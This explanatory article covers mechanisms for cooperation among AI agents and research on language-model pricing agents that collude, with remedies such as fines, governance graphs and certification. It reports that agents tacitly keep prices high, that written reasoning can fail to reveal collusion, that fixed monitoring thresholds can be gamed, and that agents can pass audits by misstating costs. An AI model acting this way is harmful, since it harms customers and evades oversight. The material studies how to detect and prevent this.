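False identities are a problem here too. If new accounts start in good standing, an agent can defect, open another account and defect again, earning 3 points a round instead of 2. Preventing this would require a fee of more than 1 point for each new account.

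### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. It publishes its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. The first agent's payoffs are now:

| First agent | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
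| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is the best choice if the other agent delegates. A good mediator therefore gives an incentive guarantee in this game. But mutual defection is still stable, because an agent whose partner defects gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects.

Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in a 2009 paper. They focused mainly on agreements that neither individual agents nor groups of agents would have reason to break. They also proved that in any symmetric game, where all participants face the same choices and payoffs, there is a mediator that makes it stable for everyone to delegate and achieves the highest possible total payoff.

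In more complicated games, the best plan may be unknown in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators alongside learning agents. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's plan wasn't in their interests or because they could exploit those who had delegated. To address this, they added constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

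### Contracts

Agents can also sign a contract that attaches payments to actions. Suppose the contract requires an agent that defects to pay the other agent 2 points. An agent that defects against a cooperator now keeps 3 − 2 = 1 point, and if both defect, the payments cancel out and each keeps 1. An agent that cooperates gets 2 points whether its partner cooperates or defects, since a defecting partner pays it 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 1 point would have the same effect.

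The contract takes effect only if both agents sign. Signing can't hurt, but an agent gains nothing by being the only one to sign, so both refusing is also stable. Someone must also be able to observe the actions and collect the payments. Some benefits can't be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an item with sentimental value may be worth little to anyone else.

### A cooperative equilibrium exists, but so do others

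Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four approaches. It applies to any game in which each participant chooses one action, at the same time as the others. Let *s\** be a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Let *a* be a combination of actions that everyone strictly prefers, so that *uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*s\**) for every participant *i*. Then the payoffs from *a* are achievable in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium:

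- with a mediator or a contract
- with repetition, or with reputation based on the full record, if the chance of another round is high enough

An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it remains stable from every point the game could reach, even after someone departs from the plan. This rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would want to carry out.

In the prisoner's dilemma, *s\** is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation. The theorem doesn't imply that agents will reach *a*. Tewolde and colleagues note that under all four sets of rules, it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to reject any contract and defect. An agent has to find the cooperative equilibrium and have reason to expect that the others will find it too.

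An outside party can sometimes remove the bad equilibria by promising payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two firms that each choose a language or structured format for their negotiating agents. Both lose 2 points if the formats differ. If both choose language, the first firm gets 5 points and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, these payoffs are reversed. A platform promises 8 points to a firm that chooses language when the other doesn't. Language is then the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing.

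The same approach would work for contracts. If a platform promised half a point to any agent that signed when its partner refused, refusing would no longer be stable. But the promise has to be credible, and Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that can make or enforce payments.

### Six models and five games

*CoopEval* tested whether language models find the cooperative equilibrium. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two models. Newer models have since superseded all of these, and GPT-4o was already old at the time. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points.

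The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the public-goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. A fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check.

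For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which one to use. With repetition and reputation, models saw the last three rounds and there was an 80% chance of another. (For records cut short like this, the paper proves only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. Three rounds are enough in the prisoner's dilemma, since three rounds of punishment cost 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average and defecting gains 1.)

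The experiment produced over 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The results for single games are rescaled from the paper's average payoffs.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
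| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Eight of the nine models they tested, including the newer GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the exception was again GPT-4o.

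Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the other two games, a large difference that its average does not show. Contracts had the most consistent results across the four games.

In the stag hunt, the ranking was almost reversed. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and hunting the stag is already stable if each expects the other to join. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did worst with contracts, at about 3.5 each. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. If the agents only need reassurance about each other, a contract may just add more ways to make mistakes.

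### Simulated selection

People may switch to whichever agents earn the most. A simulation of this started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. At each step, models that scored above average became more common and the rest became rarer. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The average rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediators. The method didn't suit reputation, where partners change every round.

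This is encouraging because it means that, under these rules, cooperative models did better than models that tried to exploit them. But selection could only change the shares of six fixed models. The models did not learn, and nobody introduced a new agent designed to exploit them. The simulation therefore shows which of the six would win, but not whether cooperation would survive an agent that adapts.

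There were some signs of exploitation before selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public-goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. The researchers describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" in such deals. Qwen3-30B and both versions of Gemini earned more than the 1.5 points available from full cooperation, which is possible only if other players pay them.

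### Why contracts did better than reputation

All four approaches can sustain cooperation in theory, so the theorem doesn't explain the ranking. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that they differ in *strategic legibility*, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and work out what to do. A contract states the new payoffs. A mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and then decide how to respond. (Obvious strategy-proofness expresses a similar idea for auctions.)

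Several results support this. Models given the longer record did worse than those that saw only their partner's own record, even though the theory requires the longer one. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of decisions with reputation, far more often than under other rules. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

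With the shorter record, raising the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32 points. Expecting more rounds should make cooperation more attractive, so the models were probably not following the strategy in the proof.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't fit all the results, is that a good contract or mediator can make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do, while repetition and reputation can't. No mediator can do this in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game, but mediators did better in both than in the public-goods game, where a mediator can do this. The quality of the proposals also mattered. In the public-goods game, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often proposed mediators that failed to make delegating stable.

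### How far the ranking generalises

*CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each approach. Tewolde warns that mediators and contracts may have succeeded partly because of the proposal and voting stage, while the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. An online marketplace that showed a simple "good standing" label might do much better than those systems, but it would have to decide who deserved the label, a judgment the tested versions left to each agent.

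A broader objection is that simple games reveal little about how agents will behave in real dealings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that current models are sensitive to wording, have probably seen these games in training and may behave differently when they recognise a test. *CoopEval* used neutral labels for the actions and never named the games, but in a sample response printed in the paper, Gemini still wrote "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

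Models may also cooperate for bad reasons. Kundu and colleagues gave models a score for how similar their decisions were to the other player's. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. One argument for doing this is that cooperating has the higher expected payoff in the game above if the other agent is more than 50% likely to switch whenever you do. (Many decision theorists reject this argument, since your choice doesn't cause the other agent's.) But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when they were told the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, so anyone who could forge such a score could exploit them.

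These objections weaken the ranking more than they weaken the case for changing the rules. A contract that makes defection unprofitable does so in any setting where the payoffs are right and someone collects the payments. But each setting needs its own test of whether a given model will sign a good contract and refuse a bad one.

### Cooperation against outsiders

The theorem requires *a* to be better for every participant, but sets no condition on how it affects anyone else. Suppose the two agents work for competing sellers, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The payoffs could be the same: 2 points each at high prices, 1 each at low prices, and 3 for a seller that undercuts the other. A contract that fines the undercutter 2 points then stabilises a cartel, and a mediator could also set both prices high.

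*CoopEval* and the paper by Kundu and colleagues both warn about collusion. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders in the model as participants. For example, buyers would reject a collusive contract between sellers if they had to approve it. This works if the designer knows who the outsiders are and can give them a say, but a contract between two agents may affect thousands of people who never hear of it.

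The operator can help because somebody has to enforce the contract. A platform can refuse to collect payments that depend on a seller's price, and this check is as exact as a price cap. Sellers can still make the payments elsewhere, though, and the platform has no comparable check on repetition, which requires no agreement.

### Mechanism cards

AI companies publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes a similar *mechanism card* for the rules through which agents interact. It would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version tested, and its measured performance and safety failures. For the contracts in *CoopEval*, a card might read as follows:

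| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Observable actions; payments that someone can enforce |
| Guarantee | Any outcome that all participants prefer to an existing equilibrium can be stable |
| Not guaranteed | That agents will reach this outcome; universal refusal is also stable |
| Version tested | Each agent proposes a contract; a vote selects one; all must sign |
| Performance | 0.801 across four dilemmas; 4.33 out of 5 in the stag hunt |
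| Observed failures | Some models earned less than they would have if everyone had defected |
| Effects on outsiders | Not tested |

Such a card would let a platform rule out mechanisms it can't support, like contracts when no one can enforce payments. Tewolde doesn't expect any one mechanism to be best everywhere, since designers control different things in different settings. The mechanisms' effects on outsiders are untested because none of the five games included anyone outside the deal. Tewolde describes ongoing work on whether these mechanisms also make harmful collusion easier, and on how well they work when agents are deceptive.

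## Pricing agents that learn to collude

When sellers cooperate on prices, their customers pay more. A marketplace would like to guarantee that its sellers compete, but an enforcement point can't check for competition the way it checks a price cap. Firms can also collude without communicating, as a small example shows.

### Two firms and one product

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 − *Q* dollars, where *Q* is their combined output. Economists call this a Cournot market, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

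If the other firm produces *r* units, a firm that produces *q* earns *q*(90 − *q* − *r*), which is highest when *q* = (90 − *r*)/2. Both firms meet this condition when each produces 30, so neither can gain by changing only its own output. A monopolist that owned both firms would produce 22.5 units in each. If the separate firms do the same, one of them can cheat by producing (90 − 22.5)/2 = 33.75.

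| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | $40 | $900 |
| Both collude | 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 |
| One cheats | 33.75 and 22.5 | $43.75 | $1,139.06 and $759.38 |

Now suppose both firms play grim trigger, with competition as the punishment. Let *δ* be the *discount factor*, the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. Colluding earns 1,012.5/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cheating earns 1,139.06 + 900*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Collusion is therefore stable if

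*δ* ≥ (1,139.06 − 1,012.5)/(1,139.06 − 900) ≈ 0.53.

A firm that sets its output every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it easily passes this test.

Less patient firms can still collude, but at a lower price. If each produces 27 units, the price is $46, each earns $972, and the collusion is stable for any *δ* above 0.22. In general, the threshold for an output of *q* per firm is 9(30 − *q*)/(150 − *q*), which falls to zero as *q* approaches 30, so firms with any positive *δ* can sustain some price above $40.

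Platforms rarely know the firms' costs or the demand for their product. A platform that knew both could cap the price at $40. If the cost rose to $40 a unit, the competitive price would be $60, and a $40 cap would leave no firm a profit.

### How large a fine has to be

A regulator can try to make collusion unprofitable instead. Each firm gains $112.50 a round from colluding. If the regulator detects collusion with probability 0.25, the fine must be at least $112.50/0.25 = $450 for each round of collusion.

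A fine of that size works however patient the firms are. A slightly smaller fine can be enough, because only firms that stay in the cartel pay it. With a discount factor of 0.95, any fine above about $402 makes cheating on the cartel worthwhile.

Smaller price increases may be harder to detect. The firms that charge $46 gain $72 a round each, which is more than the expected fine of $45 if the fine is $450 and the chance of detection drops to 0.1. The regulator also needs to know that each firm would have earned $900 under competition, which nobody can observe while the firms are colluding.

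### Programs that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to collude by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given recent prices. It chooses prices partly at random and updates the table with the results. Two such programs sold similar but not identical products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93.

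The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they settled well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both later returned to high prices. Learning to do this took about 1.5 million rounds, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), and few firms would let a program experiment with their prices for that long.

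Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds and told each one to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and another pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and repeats part of it with DeepSeek-V3.1.

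Many of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some of the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and found that prices rose when they ran the simulations again.

Learning programs do not always collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in all possible ways. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Language models could keep prices high even in this market, depending on how the researchers connected them to it.

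### Telling models not to collude

The easiest remedy is to forbid collusion in the prompt. Riemer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, using two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In the last column below, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

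| Condition | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with fines set by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 0.39 |

With the prohibition, customers paid more, and the firms earned less because their pricing had become erratic. An inspector who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that the prohibition had worked. Riemer and colleagues found that similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure may be partly due to the small model. In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was monitored lowered a similar price-based index from 0.57 to 0.24.

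Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal collusion either. Riemer and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations as it wrote. The profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the pattern's strength and direction. But another copy of the model, given the written reasoning, estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Seven models acting as judges also missed the shift. This shows that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect its pricing when researchers intervene directly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

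High prices may also have causes other than collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. If the agents are colluding, the rival should punish the cut. Only one of nine prompted models punished cuts reliably enough to make them unprofitable. Many of the others followed fixed habits, such as anchoring on particular numbers, and kept them when the researchers changed the currency unit.

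Whether anyone punishes price cuts affects the choice of remedy. If nobody does, a competent rival can undercut the high price and keep the extra profit, so new competition may be enough to bring prices down. If somebody does, new sellers have reason to charge the high price too.

### When the agents differ

Most of these experiments used two copies of the same program. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents and ran each combination ten times. They told "patient" agents to value future profits highly and "short-sighted" ones to ignore them.

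| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One without access to its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient models | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient models | $1.63 | 11% |
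| Five patient models | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Assad and colleagues found similar evidence in real markets. Margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

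The results for larger groups are less reassuring than they look, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers should push prices lower. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts the competitive price for four sellers at $1.33 under the standard demand settings, and the same calculation gives about $1.31 for five. Compared with those prices, groups of four models charged 23% too much and groups of five charged 15% too much.

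Lee also tested whether having sellers use models from different companies reduces collusion. He put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Markets with only Claude or only Gemini captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available from collusion, and DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

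On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini tended to raise collusion and adding Claude tended to lower it, although Claude colluded most when every seller used it. A platform therefore could not reliably reduce collusion just by requiring sellers to use different vendors.

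Unequal costs may be a bigger obstacle to collusion. Luo and colleagues let agents choose between strategies they had learned in advance. When costs were equal, choosing a collusive strategy could be rational for Q-learners, UCB agents and language models. The Q-learners colluded much less when costs were unequal.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) contains a theorem about how much damage one independent seller can do to a cartel. In its model, *N* sellers have no costs and set prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. The sellers' strategies start in equilibrium, possibly at the monopoly price of 1. One seller then switches to a *no-regret* strategy, which earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would have.

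The argument is short if this seller originally earned no more than an equal share, 1/*N*. Let *u* be its average profit after switching. Since the original strategies were in equilibrium, *u* is at most about 1/*N*. No fixed price *p* would have earned more than *u*, so the rivals' lowest price can have exceeded *p* in at most a share *u*/*p* of the rounds. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the rivals' lowest price averages at most *u*(1 + ln(1/*u*)), and hence at most

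(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

The upper limit on the average market price is 0.85 with two sellers, which barely constrains it, but falls to about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove this bound for any seller with at most the median profit. They also show that it fails if the other agents can recognise the switch and adapt to it. Prices can then stay high however many sellers there are.

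### The governance-graph experiment

Fines might prevent collusion where prompts don't, and *Institutional AI* includes the most detailed test of this. Pierucci and colleagues had two language-model firms sell two products in a Cournot market. Each firm had a cost advantage in a different product, which it could make for $40 a unit while the other firm's cost was $50. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product it can make more cheaply and faces no competition.

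To detect this, the researchers summed the squares of the firms' market shares, a standard measure of concentration. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer of each product sells about 64% of it, so the measure is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54. If each firm has one product to itself, the measure is 1. The researchers combined this with a measure of how far each firm specialises to assign a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

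The experiment compared three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, firms were told only to maximise profit. In the second, a written notice also prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, they operated under the public governance graph.

The Oracle, which detects violations, was a program with fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for high concentration, specialisation, simultaneous moves and suspiciously similar quantities. The Controller responded to a first violation with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was a temporary suspension. Firms could recover good standing by behaving well for several rounds. Every round, each firm saw its own status, its rival's, and advice on how to recover.

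There were 90 runs in each condition, spread evenly over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the average tier for two Grok firms from 3.2 to 2.4, but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.9 to 3.6.

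The measured effect is large, but it doesn't prove that firms under the graph will compete. If the sanctions had made compliance every firm's best choice, and the firms had understood this, there would have been almost nothing to punish. Instead the Controller imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment also doesn't establish that, in every round, the expected sanction was at least as large as the gain from colluding.

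The size of the fines probably matters a lot. In the one-product market above, with a one-in-four chance of detection, a fine of 35% of profit has an expected cost of $89, which is less than the $112.50 gain. A fine of 75% has an expected cost of $190, which exceeds it. In the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, where fines barely helped, they came to only a few per cent of profit, while collusion had raised profits by more than a fifth.

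A more basic problem is that the collusion tier uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the Oracle polices. The notices also included advice to diversify. A firm could follow this advice, avoid fines and lower its tier while still restricting its total output. In the one-product market, the concentration measure is 0.5 whether two firms produce 22.5 units each or 30 units each, because their shares are equal, but the price is $55 in the first case and $40 in the second.

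The Oracle's check for similar quantities wouldn't settle this, since equal firms also produce equal quantities when they compete. Total profit fell by 16% under the governance graph, which suggests that competition did increase somewhat, but the fines account for part of the drop. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They also tested only two firms at a time, and chose the fines and other settings after pilot runs in the same market.

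### Changing how the market works

A platform can also change the market itself to make collusion less profitable or harder to sustain. Chen, Peng and colleagues point out in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) that a market's payment rule is also the reward that trading agents learn from.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning bidders tend to collude on low bids in first-price auctions, and that switching to a second-price auction disrupts this. But second-price auctions aren't safer in general. Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimising bidders underpaid in them, and bidding rings can exploit them more easily. The best format depends on how the bidders learn, which the auctioneer usually can't observe.

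**Steering buyers.** Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied platforms that show buyers the cheaper seller more prominently. This rewards undercutting, but it also reduces what firms earn in a price war. Suppose the two firms in the first example set prices instead of quantities, and the platform sends every buyer to the cheaper one. A firm that slightly undercuts the collusive price of $55 takes almost the whole monopoly profit of $2,025, but both firms earn nothing in the price war that follows. Collusion is then stable if *δ* is at least (2,025 − 1,012.5)/2,025 = 0.5, slightly less than the 0.53 needed before.

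The platform can avoid this by protecting a seller that cuts its price from retaliation, for example by keeping it prominent for some time afterwards. Johnson and colleagues also studied rules that take past prices into account. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) trained Q-learners under both kinds of rule and then tested them without steering. The collusion index was 0.07 for agents trained under the simple rule, 0.04 for those trained under the rule that uses past prices, and 0.88 for those trained without steering. These tests measure what the agents had learned, not what buyers would pay while the platform was steering them. The simple rule also left one seller charging $1.45 and the other $1.72.

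**Hiding prices.** A cartel can't punish cheating that it doesn't notice. Keppo and colleagues derive a version of the stability condition for a firm whose rival detects cheating with probability *ρ*. Applied to the Cournot example, it becomes

*δ* ≥ 126.56/(126.56 + 112.5*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 1 this gives 0.53 again, and with *ρ* = 0.25 it gives 0.82. A platform can refuse to supply competitors' price histories, which is easy to enforce. But customers have to be able to see a retailer's prices, so rivals can see them too.

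Damages grow with the overcharge, whereas a fixed fine is the same whether a cartel charges $46 or $55. If firms are going to collude anyway and face only a fixed fine, they may as well charge $55. Garra draws on a model by Harrington (2005) in which fixed fines don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but larger damages lower it. In the Cournot example, each firm overcharges by $15 on 22.5 units, or $337.50 a round. With a one-in-four chance of having to repay this, a firm expects to lose about $84, which is less than the $112.50 it gains by colluding. Damages would have to be at least 1.33 times the overcharge to cancel that gain.

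Garra tested expected damages by reducing each agent's profit according to its accumulated overcharge and the probability of detection. The agents saw only their reduced profits and didn't know the formula. For the more collusive of the two prompts, the price index fell from 0.57 to 0.08. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level had a larger effect. The index fell to −0.37, meaning that prices were below the new competitive level. Garra ran each combination only seven times, with a single model. The damages formula used the true competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

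**Changing how agents learn.** Sivachandran and Paleja's method, CURB, targets the threat of punishment. It compares how an agent behaves after its rival cheats with how it behaves after its rival cooperates, and lowers the agent's reward in proportion to the difference. They prove that two agents cannot settle into an equilibrium that depends on punishment if the penalty is large enough.

The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because two agents that always charged the monopoly price would also avoid the penalty. CURB therefore adds invented experiences in which an agent cheats and nobody retaliates. This part has no proof, but in experiments the penalty and the invented experiences together reduced the collusion index for Q-learners from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced it partway, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it.

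CURB is a rule for building agents, and a platform can't impose it without access to each seller's training process. A seller also has little reason to adopt a rule that lowers its profits. If regulators want agents built this way, someone has to inspect them.

### The case for certifying pricing agents

Riemer and colleagues argue that reasoning agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and largely tolerates *tacit collusion*, where firms keep prices high without an agreement. Riemer and colleagues think this tolerance rests on the belief that people find tacit collusion difficult. But AI agents can do it easily, their prompts may contain no hint of it, and their written reasoning may not reveal it, so the main option left is to test how they behave.

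One objection is that experiments in simple laboratory markets overstate the danger. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets have additional features that help colluders, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. Some do, but the evidence on unequal costs and mixed algorithms shows that real conditions can also hinder collusion. Another objection is that courts could judge firms by their prices instead of their intentions. The reply is that high prices often have innocent causes, so high prices alone don't show who is to blame.

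There is also some evidence that an agent could pass certification. The same method of changing the model's behaviour through its internal activations could bring the average price down to $1.49, close to the competitive price of $1.47. It also worked with three sellers, at other price scales and in a different family of models, and it still had some effect when only some of the sellers used it.

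Certification is difficult mainly because an agent's behaviour depends on its setup as well as its rivals. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price each round. When models instead received a summary and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, two of them moved towards competitive prices. Certifying the model alone would not account for this difference. The certificate would also have to cover the prompt, the data and the form of the output, and the seller could change any of these the next day.

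Passing a test against a copy of itself may not show how an agent will price against different agents. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other profited by staying just below it, which kept both prices above cost. It can also be unclear which agent should fail. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, which followed it. The GPT sellers would have passed a test based only on profits, even though their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

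These are good reasons to test agents in many combinations and to measure prices as well as profits. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts could be part of such a test. The case for giving up on certification is weaker, because fines and damages also need adjusting when the sellers change. Collina and colleagues' theorem even suggests that in a large market, certifying a few sellers could protect the other sellers' customers, provided the uncertified agents don't adapt.

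Regulators could also keep checking agents after they enter the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit of the data that a seller's algorithm collects. Roughly, it tests whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. A seller that avoids profitable price cuts to protect a cartel would fail. The audit evaluates the seller's behavior in the actual market and doesn't require access to the algorithm's code or evidence of an agreement.

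The test depends on knowing the seller's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that an algorithm can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. The same trick works in the Cournot example. If both firms claimed a cost of $32.50 a unit instead of $10, the competitive output would be (100 − 32.5)/3 = 22.5 units each, which is what each firm produces in the cartel. To catch them, the regulator would have to check the firms' actual costs, for instance from their invoices.

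## Trading halts on stock exchanges

A stock exchange halts trading when a price crosses a threshold. Its matching engine, the software that pairs buy orders with sell orders, then rejects every order. The exchange doesn't need to know anyone's costs to do this. Nobody disputes that these halts, also called *circuit breakers*, come with an unconditional guarantee that trading will stop, but economists have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether they calm a falling market.

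### Market-wide halts

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on Black Monday in October 1987. A presidential commission then recommended trading halts, and the exchanges introduced them in 1988. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe the current rules, which compare the S&P 500 index of large companies with its previous close:

- If the index falls 7%, trading in all shares and related derivatives stops for 15 minutes.
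- If it falls 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes.
- If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day.

The first two thresholds apply only until 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, and each can stop trading only once a day.

South Korea halts trading when the index falls by 8%, 15% or 20% and stays below that threshold for a minute. The first two thresholds each stop trading for 20 minutes, after which the exchange collects orders for another ten minutes and matches them in a single auction. The third closes the market for the day.

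### Price bands for single shares

A single share can crash while the index barely moves. US exchanges therefore also use price bands, which they introduced after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a cent. The bands work as follows:

1. The reference price is the average price of the share's trades over the last five minutes.
2. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below the reference price. For most others it is 10%.
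3. Exchanges refuse any trade outside the band.
4. If the cheapest offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction. The same happens if the highest bid stays at the top.

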